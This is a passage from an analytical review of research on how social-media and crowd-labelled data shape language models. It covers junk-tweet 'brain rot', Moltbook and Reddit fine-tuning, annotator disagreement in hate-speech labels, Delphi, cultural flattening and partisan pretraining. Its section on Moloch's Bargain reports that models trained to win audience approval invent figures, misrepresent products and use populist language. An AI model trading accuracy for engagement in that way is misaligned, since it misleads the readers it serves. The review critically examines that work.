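| Model | Science: no tweets | Control | Junk | Risk: no tweets | Control | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 |

Junk data lowered every model's science score relative to the control, but Qwen2.5 7B, which is nearly as large as Llama, lost only 4.5 points, compared with Llama's 14.9. Qwen's risk score barely changed. The abstract's figures come from Llama alone, so they are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

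The one larger model that Xing and colleagues tried declined almost as much as the smaller one. On the science questions without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 70B fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after junk training, and the 8B model fell from 47.5 to 41.6. But the larger model had no control group, so some of its loss may come from the extra training itself. Leading models in late 2026 also receive far more training in reasoning than either Llama did, and the study tested no model with comparable training.

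The damage grew with the proportion of junk. As it rose from 0 to 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent, Llama's science score fell from 72.1 to 71.2, 69.3, 64.1 and 57.2. A developer whose collection is one-fifth junk would lose about a point. Under the second definition, semantic quality, only the 100 per cent junk set lowered the science score, from the control's 76.6 to 67.7. The risk score was almost the same for junk (84.4) as for the control (83.8).

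The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, mattered as much as the tweets. With a rate ten times higher, Llama's score on science questions without step-by-step reasoning fell to 25.2 after training on junk tweets, about the same as guessing. With a rate ten times lower, the score was 46.3, close to the original 47.5, but the model also predicted the tweets less well.

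Training on new text does not have to do this much damage. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes updating six open models on 6 to 40 billion tokens of web pages filtered for educational value, without catastrophic forgetting. That is thousands of times as much text as Xing and colleagues used. The comparison somewhat favors educational pages, because the collection deliberately keeps pages that recur across web crawls, and the models had probably seen some of them before.

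### Popularity, length and skipped reasoning

Selecting tweets by popularity and selecting them by length did different kinds of damage. Xing and colleagues trained Llama on tweets chosen by only one of the two criteria and compared each set with its opposite. Selecting by popularity lowered the science score by 16.6 points, and selecting by length lowered it by 10. Length did slightly more harm on long texts (16.9 points against 13.7) and much more on harmful requests, where it raised the risk score by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popularity. Popularity was the better indicator of brain rot only for reasoning, although the abstract calls it the better indicator in general.

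GPT-4o-mini classified Llama's wrong answers to science questions. After training on short, popular tweets, Llama gave 501 wrong answers, of which 74.8 per cent contained no reasoning. After training on short tweets of any popularity, it gave 402, of which 29.8 per cent contained no reasoning. It makes sense that training on short texts teaches a model to stop early. It is much less clear why popularity should add to this, and Xing and colleagues do not explain the mechanism.

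Repetition can't be the cause of the damage, because the junk tweets contained fewer exact duplicates than the control (5.1 per cent against 14.1). The junk was also angrier and more negative, much like the tweets that Milli and colleagues found Twitter's algorithm favouring. But under the second definition of junk, the high-quality tweets were more negative and did less damage, so negativity alone doesn't explain it either.

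The cause of these tweets' popularity is also uncertain. The paper dates the collection to 2010, but it counts quotes, a feature Twitter introduced in 2015. If the tweets are that old, people spread them without a ranked feed, and the experiment has little relevance to today's algorithms. If they are more recent, ranking probably helped make them popular.

### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues first tried to restore Llama's reasoning without more training. When the model criticised its own answers and tried again, it made more mistakes than before. Critiques from GPT-4o-mini worked better, and after six rounds Llama skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model, though GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, was supplying part of the reasoning.

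More training helped unevenly. Increasing the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, shrank the gap to the original model from 22.9 points to 9 on long texts and from 27.4 to 17.4 on risk, but only from 20.0 to 17.3 on science. Further pretraining on the control tweets helped less.

They conclude from this that the damage is deeply internalised, but the remedies they tested were too weak to show that. The control tweets themselves lower most scores, and the instruction examples come from Alpaca, a 2023 collection that was not designed to teach reasoning. A developer today would first try training on worked solutions to hard problems. The result still shows that a light round of ordinary chat training, which many small teams would consider sufficient, does not undo the harm.

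### A personality test for a model

The result most likely to be quoted is the least reliable. Xing and colleagues gave the models TRAIT, a multiple-choice questionnaire adapted from human personality tests. Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 without training on tweets, 39.7 after training on the control tweets and 75.7 after training on the junk tweets.

The other models did not change in the same way as Llama. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.5, 0.3 and 1.1. Qwen3 4B started at 21.5 and fell to 0.8 after training on the control data and 2.1 after training on the junk, while its conscientiousness rose from 53 to above 90 with either dataset. Viral tweets are unlikely to make a model conscientious, so the extra training more likely changed how Qwen3 handles multiple-choice questions. The same could be true of Llama.

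In people, such scores are useful because they correlate with behavior in other settings. The study doesn't test whether this is true of Llama's scores. Llama's higher risk score is better evidence of a problem, because it is based on what the model writes when someone asks for help with something harmful.

### Reddit posts and posts by machines

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the same idea on other platforms. They fine-tuned adapters for Qwen2.5-14B on 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents write nearly all the posts, and others on the same number of Reddit posts for comparison. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 36.6 per cent to 18.7 after the strongest Moltbook training and to 21.4 after the equivalent Reddit training. Both scores are near or below what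 guessing would give.

Without the Reddit comparison, the whole fall would have looked as if machine-written text had caused it. Brach and colleagues attribute it to social media content in general, but that conclusion is too broad because they had no comparison with books or ordinary web pages. Llama's results with web pages show that raw text of any kind can lower some scores.

The posts in this experiment were not selected for popularity, and an automatic classifier labelled anger as the main emotion in only 0.03 per cent of the Moltbook posts. So neither popularity nor hostility is necessary for a loss of this kind. Scores for more general misbehaviour also dipped on both platforms, but they were lowest at the middle strength of training and had wide margins of error.

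### Approval as the reward

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what models learn from competing for attention. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts that an audience would prefer.

In the social media task, the model receives a news article and an instruction to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". It writes two versions. GPT-4o-mini then plays 20 readers, each with a short biography, who comment on both posts and choose one to like. The readers never see the article, so they can't penalize a post for departing from it. El and Zou acknowledge that real readers sometimes can.

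They compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing post and trains the model to imitate the winner, including the reasoning the model wrote before it. For an article a and a winning post m, the loss is −log π(m | a), the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. Text feedback adds a second task, in which the model also learns to predict what each reader thought:

L = −log π(m | a) − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, both posts)

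Here tᵢ is reader i's comment, and the sum runs over all 20 readers. The idea is that a comment, unlike a choice alone, shows which part of a post appealed to the reader.

Both methods produced modest gains. With text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would be a tie. The abstract describes this as a 7.5 per cent engagement boost, but the study did not count real likes.

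The abstract also reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024, while Llama's share fell. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, and the results differed again.

| Model and audience | Disinformation before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Win rate (rejection / feedback) |
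|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 55.4% / 57.5% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% | 52.4% / 55.7% |
| Llama, biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | 52.8% / 52.4% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% | 55.1% / 55.8% |

The models won more often after training in all eight cases, but disinformation fell in five of them. Llama's rate fell to 5.53 per cent, which was still higher than Qwen's rate after it rose. El and Zou report an average increase of 71 per cent for the audience with biographies. This figure is the mean of four relative changes, and it is large mostly because Qwen's rate started low. The average rate rose from 4.7 to 5.2 per cent.

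"Disinformation" here means only that a post contained a number missing from the article, regardless of intent. GPT-4o checked each post for such numbers. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and the trained model wrote 80. The check misses false accusations that contain no figures, and it would count a true number from another source as disinformation.

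Two other harms increased more consistently. Populist language in the election statements, such as "take back" or "the system is broken", rose for both models and with both audiences. With the biographical readers and text feedback, it rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama. Misrepresentation in sales pitches also rose in every case, though from low rates. For Qwen, for example, it went from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent. Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media, however, rose with the first audience but on average fell slightly with the second.

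Two of the abstract's three headline trade-offs combine results from different experiments. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0 per cent rise in deception comes from Llama trained with text feedback. In the elections task, the gain in votes comes from Llama, and the rise in disinformation and populism comes from Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from a single trained model. The full results also show a trade-off, but it is less consistent than the abstract suggests.

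### A control that the reward experiment lacks

Xing and colleagues could separate the effect of training on popular tweets from the effect of training on any tweets. El and Zou could not, because they did not train a comparison model on a random selection of its own posts. Some of the change they found could therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the audience's preferences.

Imitating winning posts should at most double the share of posts with invented numbers, but Qwen's share rose from 1.66 to 3.97 per cent with rejection fine-tuning. Even if readers always preferred a post with an invented number, the share among winners would be 1 − (1 − 0.0166)², or 3.3 per cent, because a pair has two chances of including such a post. Either something besides the readers' taste contributed, or the starting figure was too low. The starting figure may well have been too low, since untrained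 Qwen scored 2.70 per cent in the other experiment, and the two figures should be similar because its posts can't depend on who will later judge them. Starting from 2.70 per cent, the limit would be 5.3 per cent, which is above the rate Qwen reached.

The check with real people covered only sales. The 38 paid participants chose the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), close to its win rate with simulated customers. This is good evidence that the simulated customers' buying choices resemble those of real ones, but it doesn't show that social media users would reward an invented death toll.

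El and Zou also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, though OpenAI's service rejected the election data. On the social media task with biographical readers, rejection fine-tuning raised the model's win rate by 1.7 points, and text feedback lowered it by 1.0. They don't report harm rates for this model, so there is little evidence of how a stronger model, which might find honest ways to be engaging, would respond to the same pressure.

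### Culture in the two experiments

Neither study tests cultural sensitivity, and both exclude much of what it depends on. Xing and colleagues kept only English tweets written in ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters and symbols. This removes emoji, accented words and other scripts, along with much of the slang and mixed-language writing that developers want from social data. A model might get worse at school science but better at recognising a new insult, and these tests would measure only the decline in science.

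The closest evidence is that models scored lower on the hard version of CulturalBench after training on CultureBank or, with a single shared adapter, on Reddit answers. One possible reason is that the models skipped reasoning steps, but neither experiment checked for this.

Filtering for quality can keep political argument in the training data. The tweets that GPT-4o-mini rated as high quality included many long political comments, and training on them barely changed Llama's science score (76.6 against 77.2). But it raised the risk score from 61.4 to 83.8, so a developer who chose such posts would need to repeat the model's safety training afterwards.

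El and Zou's simulated readers are even further from any real society. One is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and another is an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The demographic profiles do not mention nationality, religion or language. These readers can't show whether a post would offend people in Dakar or Brisbane. Even with real readers, rejection fine-tuning would hide disagreement much as Reddit's vote scores do, because it keeps only the post that most readers prefer.

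## Disagreement among annotators, and convergence on the majority answer

Labels for offensive language also come from votes, though with far fewer voters than a popular Reddit thread. Usually three or five annotators mark each post as offensive or not, and the dataset keeps the majority label. CultureBank kept an agreement score, but a dataset that keeps only the majority label gives a model no way to distinguish a post that offended all three annotators from one that offended two of the three.

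Annotators often disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of its dialect mark each one as sexist or not. The three disagreed on 34 per cent of the comments. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. At least one annotator dissented on 48.7 per cent of the training posts.

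A small panel can also miss the majority view. Suppose 60 per cent of a community would call a certain comment sexist. The probability that most of a random panel of three would label it sexist is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65, so the panel's majority label would reflect the community's minority view 35 per cent of the time. Using five annotators only reduces this to 32 per cent. All three annotators would agree 28 per cent of the time, so some comments that look undisputed in a dataset would divide a larger group.

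### Dialect and belief

Early research on these labels focused on race in the United States. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two large collections of labelled tweets. They used a program to identify tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them, and trained a classifier on each collection.

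One classifier wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of such tweets in the English associated with white users. The other classifier wrongly marked 26.0 and 4.5 per cent as abusive, respectively. These rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, so they leave out any inoffensive tweets that the annotators had misjudged. The method of collection probably made the problem worse. The first dataset came from a search for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech list, and 77 per cent of the results were labelled "offensive".

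The same team then asked new annotators whether tweets could offend anyone. For African American English tweets, 42.5 per cent of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1 per cent when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1 per cent when annotators were asked to consider the author's likely race. The labels therefore depended partly on information that annotators don't get for most datasets. The lowest figure isn't necessarily accurate, because three quarters of the annotators were white and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

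*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined the beliefs behind such judgements. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their politics and attitudes. When posts had anti-Black content, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate them as less racist (correlation −0.57), as did people who were more conservative (−0.44).

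The links were far weaker for posts in African American English. The correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. In a second study with 571 posts, conservatives rated this dialect as more offensive and more racist, but some of those posts contained slurs or swearing. Black and white annotators in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore improve dialect labels less than the 2019 results suggest, while the panel's political balance could easily decide the label of an anti-Black post.

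### The same posts in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) tests whether nationality matters in the same way, using CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. The dataset combines 980 posts from an existing, mostly North American collection with 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people in each of those four countries and five in the United States labelled every post as hate or not, and each country's majority answer became its label for the post.

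The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2 per cent of the posts. Labels from Australia and Britain matched most often, on 83.7 per cent, and those from Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0 per cent.

Any two panels of five people will disagree about some posts, so Lee and colleagues measured a baseline that ignores nationality. They repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 annotations for each post, and these agreed on about 81 per cent of posts. Panels from two different countries agreed on 78.8 per cent on average. Nationality therefore added only about two points to the disagreement on average, although it added seven for Singapore and South Africa, far more than chance would produce. The baseline is imperfect because random groups also differ somewhat in their mix of countries. Still, much of what looks like cultural difference in CREHate may be ordinary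 disagreement between individuals.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from missing knowledge. A racist joke about Harlem, a historically Black district of New York, counted as hate in four countries but not in South Africa, where annotators may not have understood the reference. Contested data is different because it divides people who do know the background. Two of the researchers reviewed 400 disputed posts and attributed 44 per cent of the disagreements to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, and 38 per cent to subjective judgement, such as annotators' views on divisive topics. They inferred these reasons without asking the annotators.

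CREHate preserves differences between countries but uses majority voting within each one. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement among annotators from the same country ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. A post's label for Singapore can rest on a vote of three Singaporeans to two. Lee and colleagues did not examine whether the country's ethnic groups judged posts differently.

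They also tested GPT-4, a leading model at the time. It matched the American labels 80.6 per cent of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7 per cent. Asking whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" slightly lowered the match with Singaporean labels, to 73.3 per cent. Newer models may do better, but this result suggests that naming a country in the prompt does not necessarily make a model label posts as people there would.

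### When members of the same group disagree

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators, with proper pay and support, from the community that a post concerns, because outsiders may misjudge where offence becomes hatred. Community members would also be more likely to understand local references, but they may not agree on an answer.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as terms of solidarity. Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators each judged 100 posts containing a slur against their own group. Agreement was only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Telling annotators to assume that a post's author belonged to the group hardly improved agreement on whether to report the post as hate speech.

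Only 21 people completed the task, and they received no training, which may have lowered agreement. Most of the likely recruitment biases would have raised it, though. The researchers recruited through professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so the annotators had similar education and interests, yet they still disagreed. In interviews, seven of them connected their judgements to family, upbringing and personal experience. Giving each of these posts a single "community" label would imply a consensus that the annotators did not have.

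The Moroccan annotators in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study show how majority voting settles such differences. One marked about a third of the comments as sexist, while the other two marked more than half. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap, because all nine annotators in the study got at least 95 per cent of the clear test items right. They seem to have set different thresholds. Whenever the two stricter annotators agreed, their answer became the label regardless of what the third thought, and replacing one of the two with someone more lenient could have changed the label on many comments.

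### What a model learns from the winning label

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared small Arabic models, fine-tuned on the majority labels, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which received instructions and a few examples. These models were wrong on 30 to 45 per cent of the comments that annotators disagreed on and on 9 to 23 per cent of those they all labelled the same way.

The first range is better than it looks, because on contested comments the models did about as well as the people who produced the labels, or somewhat worse. Each of these comments has one dissenter among three annotators, so an annotator picked at random would be counted wrong exactly a third of the time. In many of their errors, the models gave the same label as the outvoted native speaker.

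GPT-5.6 Terra and the better small model also had similar overall scores (0.80 and 0.77), but they made different errors. The small models tended to miss implicit sexism, such as a remark about women's proper role inside a longer story. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments as sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that it had wrongly called sexist but both small models had classified correctly. The largest category, with 35 comments, was religious advice about modesty. In one, an Egyptian commenter told a woman that the hijab was an obligation for Muslim women, not a choice. None of the three Egyptian annotators considered this sexist.

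GPT-5.6 Terra made these errors even though its instructions contained the annotators' definition of sexism. A developer who used it to moderate Egyptian comments would probably remove a lot of ordinary religious talk. But three Egyptians between 20 and 31, two of them men, can't settle what Egyptian society thinks about the hijab, even when all three agree. Some Egyptian feminists might well label these comments as the model did.

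Majority labels also affect a model's confidence. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a small classifier on HateXplain's majority labels, which did not show where annotators had disagreed. Its accuracy was 80 per cent on posts the annotators had agreed about and 58 per cent on the others. When it chose the wrong label for a post that had divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", it still gave that label an average probability of 0.71.

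This division accounted for 43 per cent of the disagreements in their test set. They attribute it to different thresholds for hatred, and have some good evidence. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, and annotators who chose different labels often highlighted much the same words. That makes careless reading less likely, though with three annotators per post it can't be ruled out. "Offensive" is also the middle of three categories, so it would attract extra disagreement even if annotators only occasionally misjudged a post by one step.

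### Delphi, and a single verdict on right and wrong

Delphi applied crowdsourced labels to morality in general. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, put it online in October 2021. A user could type "helping a friend spread fake news", for example, and get the verdict "it's bad".

Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The judgements came from paid crowdworkers and were copied unchanged from earlier datasets, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi.

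Visitors soon got racist and sexist verdicts from Delphi. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it also labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children acceptable, but spending $15 billion "wasteful". The website had a disclaimer within days.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that an average of present opinions can't replace the argument and dissent through which societies revise their ethics. They also rejected the claim that Delphi only described people's morals, because the answer "you shouldn't" is an instruction. Delphi gave that answer to "drinking coffee if you're Mormon", which turns a religious rule into a general moral verdict.

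The Delphi team replied in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They describe Delphi as predicting its participants' judgements, which the team does not necessarily endorse, and report that it matched 92.8 per cent of the labels on new examples. They acknowledge that the participants were mainly educated white Americans and that Delphi has pervasive biases and little cultural awareness. As a remedy, they suggest adding explicit rules to what a model learns from the crowd. They base this on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who first proposed finding moral principles in the patterns of people's judgements and later argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgements.

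Such rules could correct a prejudice that most annotators share, but they do less to address disagreement. If Delphi is supposed to describe what people think, "it's wrong" is a poor description of a divided population, however accurately Delphi predicts the most common label.

### Higher alignment, lower diversity

The convergence is easier to measure when a model has to take the role of many different people. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), a different team from the one behind CultureManager, took this approach with the World Values Survey in *Aligned but Flattened*. They selected 80 respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, Bolivia and New Zealand, and 31 questions on subjects such as trust, religion and politics. They gave six open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, each respondent's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, and asked the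 models to answer as that person.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning on the answers of 20 other respondents per country to the same questions, and compared each model before and after. They calculated two scores:

alignment = average of S(model's answer as a person, that person's real answer)

diversity = average of 1 − S(model's answer as person i, model's answer as person j), where i and j come from different countries

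S measures how similar two answers are. For questions with unordered options, it is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. For ordered options, closer answers score higher: S = 1 − |yᵢ − yⱼ| / (k − 1), where yᵢ and yⱼ are the positions of the two answers on a scale with k options. For example, neighbouring answers on a four-point scale score 0.67. The results below are multiplied by 100.

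Fine-tuning raised alignment by 1.7 to 11.9 points and reduced diversity in all six models. The table also shows how often each model gave the most common human answer and how many different options it used per question.

| Model | Diversity, before → after | Most common human answer, before → after | Options used per question, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 40.9% → 47.6% | 2.5 → 1.1 |
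| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 40.8% → 57.7% | 2.1 → 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 41.6% → 56.5% | 2.3 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 40.6% → 55.6% | 2.7 → 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 38.5% → 52.3% | 2.4 → 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 40.2% → 54.8% | 2.6 → 1.2 |
| People | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.6 |

Cultural flattening is the loss of differences between and within groups as a model converges on a few dominant answers. After training, Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave almost everyone the same answer to a question, whichever of the 14 countries the person came from.

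Zhang and colleagues call the main pattern majority anchoring. Five of the six models ended up giving the most common human answer more often than people do. Gemma did not, although its answers were among the least varied, so a model can converge on something other than the majority answer. Similarly, on a question about attendance at religious services, most fine-tuned models favoured the answer that 39 per cent of people gave, but one version of Qwen3 settled on an answer that only 6 per cent had chosen.

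On questions with ordered options, the models sometimes defaulted to a middle answer. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of respondents said "Trust somewhat", but nearly every fine-tuned model answered "Do not trust very much" for every respondent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this answer is a strategic choice because it lies close to most human answers. Their own similarity score contradicts this, since with the distribution they report, always answering "Do not trust very much" would earn about 74 points and always answering "Trust somewhat" would earn about 79. A likelier cause may be the training sample, which they selected for varied answers. That could have made distrust more common in the sample than in the population.

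They also warn that fine-tuning can harm minorities, and point to a Nigerian group for which Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6. That drop is not typical, since three of the six models improved on this group when trained on data from all 14 countries. All six got worse when the researchers left out the American and Australian data, a decline that is hard to attribute to the influence of Western answers.

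### Why the majority answer pays

A model can get a higher alignment score while flattening the disagreement within a group. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a question. A model that always gives the majority answer matches a randomly chosen member 60 per cent of the time. A model that gives the two answers in the same proportion as the group matches 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent of the time. The second model scores eight points lower, but it represents the group's disagreement more faithfully, because two of its answers differ 48 per cent of the time, just as the answers of two randomly chosen members would.

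When a share p of annotators give the majority answer, always choosing that answer gains (1 − p)(2p − 1). The gain is zero when the group is evenly split or unanimous, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when three quarters agree.

Always giving the majority answer raises the score here because the score compares one answer with one person's answer. The cultural alignment score defined earlier compares whole distributions, so it would give 100 to the proportional model and only about 60 to the model that always gives the majority answer. Developers who report a gain in alignment therefore need to say which kind of score they used.

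The models converged even though their training answers came from survey respondents, without likes, ranking or moderators, so platforms did not cause this result. Leaving out the United States and Australia did not prevent convergence either, as diversity then ranged from 0.5 to 10.6. A developer who replaced Reddit comments with a carefully sampled survey would remove many platform distortions, but could still end up with a model that gives everyone the same answer.

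### How strong is the low-rank explanation?

Zhang and colleagues propose that models converge on the majority answer because pretraining leaves fine-tuning only a narrow space to work in. On their account, the model can't store every cultural distinction there, so it keeps the dominant patterns and loses the weaker ones. This fits earlier research suggesting that training favours low-rank solutions, which are simpler in the sense that a matrix's output has fewer independent directions.

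To test this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and pooled them. In most cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in a model's original pool remained in it after fine-tuning. For most models, the number of new neurons in the pool was less than half the size of the original pool.

This is weak evidence for the theory. Counting active neurons does not measure rank, since many neurons can vary together and a few can vary independently. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a model that has learned to give everyone the same answer may need fewer neurons to do so. The analysis also lacked a comparison with a model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions unrelated to culture, which might have shown the same change. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the analysis an interpretive lens and not a rigorous causal test.

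A simpler explanation for part of the collapse is that they set every model to give its single most probable answer. A model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly would then give the majority answer every time, so its measured diversity on that question would be zero. Supervised fine-tuning does reward learning the split. With the usual penalty of −log p, a model that gives the majority answer a probability of 0.6 receives an average penalty of 0.67 in such a group, compared with 1.85 for a model that gives it 0.99.

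The human figure of 37.9 is also hard for a model to match in this setting. It includes differences between individuals that age, class and nationality don't predict. A model that sees only those details and always picks the most likely answer could not reproduce those differences.

But this can't explain everything. The models answered in the same way before fine-tuning, yet their diversity was then between 17.5 and 31.2. The most common answer also differs between countries on at least some questions, so a model that had learned each country's usual answer would keep some diversity. Gemma scored only 0.5 after training without the American and Australian data, so even those differences had almost disappeared from its answers. Brief training may be enough to cause this. With 20 respondents per country and one pass through the data, a model might learn which answers are common overall before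 it learns who gives them.

Checking the probabilities each model assigns to every option would help separate these explanations. If a fine-tuned model still gives 40 per cent to the minority's answer, its weights still encode the disagreement, and a developer could recover it by sampling answers instead of always taking the most likely one. If the probabilities have also collapsed onto the majority answer, the loss happened in training, though showing that low rank caused it would take further experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so we also don't know whether preference tuning reduces disagreement more.

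## How partisan text changes a model's political slant

The answer a model converges on depends partly on the politics of its training text. Törnberg's surveys of posting on Twitter and X suggest that those politics can change quickly.

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of how partisan text affects a model. They continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, an early text generator. They used six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news and Reddit. They first removed posts that a classifier judged hateful, so that they could test the effect of ordinary partisan text.

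The researchers measured the effect with the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10. RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ... with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to words like "agree" and "oppose".

The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-leaning Reddit posts had the largest effect, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and training for longer on more text did not push the model to the extremes. Text written after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 usually left the models further from the centre than earlier text did.

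Social media had more influence than news on RoBERTa's social values, but news had more influence on its economic values. Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. News changed the economic score by 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suspect this is because news often covers the economy, while political arguments on social media tend to be about social issues.

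### From slanted text to unequal errors

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation. On one of the two hate-speech sets, all five models had an overall accuracy between 88.3 and 88.8 per cent. Their scores for hate speech against particular groups varied more.

| Further pretraining | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Christians | Men | White people |
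|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues report the reverse for men and white people, but that pattern is less consistent, since the version trained on right-leaning Reddit had the best score for white people and the worst for men. The gaps are at most about three points, and the breakdown by group has no margins of error.

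In misinformation detection, left- and right-leaning models were each more likely to miss false claims from their own side. Both right-leaning versions failed to flag a false statement by Trump about record crime, and both left-leaning versions failed to flag one by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint.

The study doesn't trace how slanted text causes errors in later tasks, but the likely reason is that fine-tuning builds a classifier on word associations the model has already learned. If a forum treats "race mixing" as an ordinary political complaint, a model pretrained further on its posts will associate the phrase with ordinary politics, and the classifier will need stronger evidence to label a post hateful.

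Suppose the original model gives a post a 57 per cent probability of being hateful (log-odds of 0.3), and the system flags anything above 50 per cent. If partisan pretraining lowers the log-odds by 0.5, the probability falls to 45 per cent and the post is no longer flagged. The same change to a blatant slur with log-odds of 4 lowers its probability only from 98 to 97 per cent. The extra errors therefore fall on ambiguous posts about particular groups, and a developer who checks only overall accuracy can easily miss them.

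*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes work by Lerner and Yvon on machine translation of European Parliament speeches. Models translated speeches from the traditional left and right parties better than those from the radical left and far right, but they also did poorly on the Greens, so unequal errors do not always follow the left–right scale.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues combined the partisan models, which together scored 90.9 per cent on misinformation, compared with 88.6 for the best single partisan model. They did not test a combination of equally many non-partisan models, so the gain may come from combining models rather than viewpoints.

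### Tuning a model to take a side

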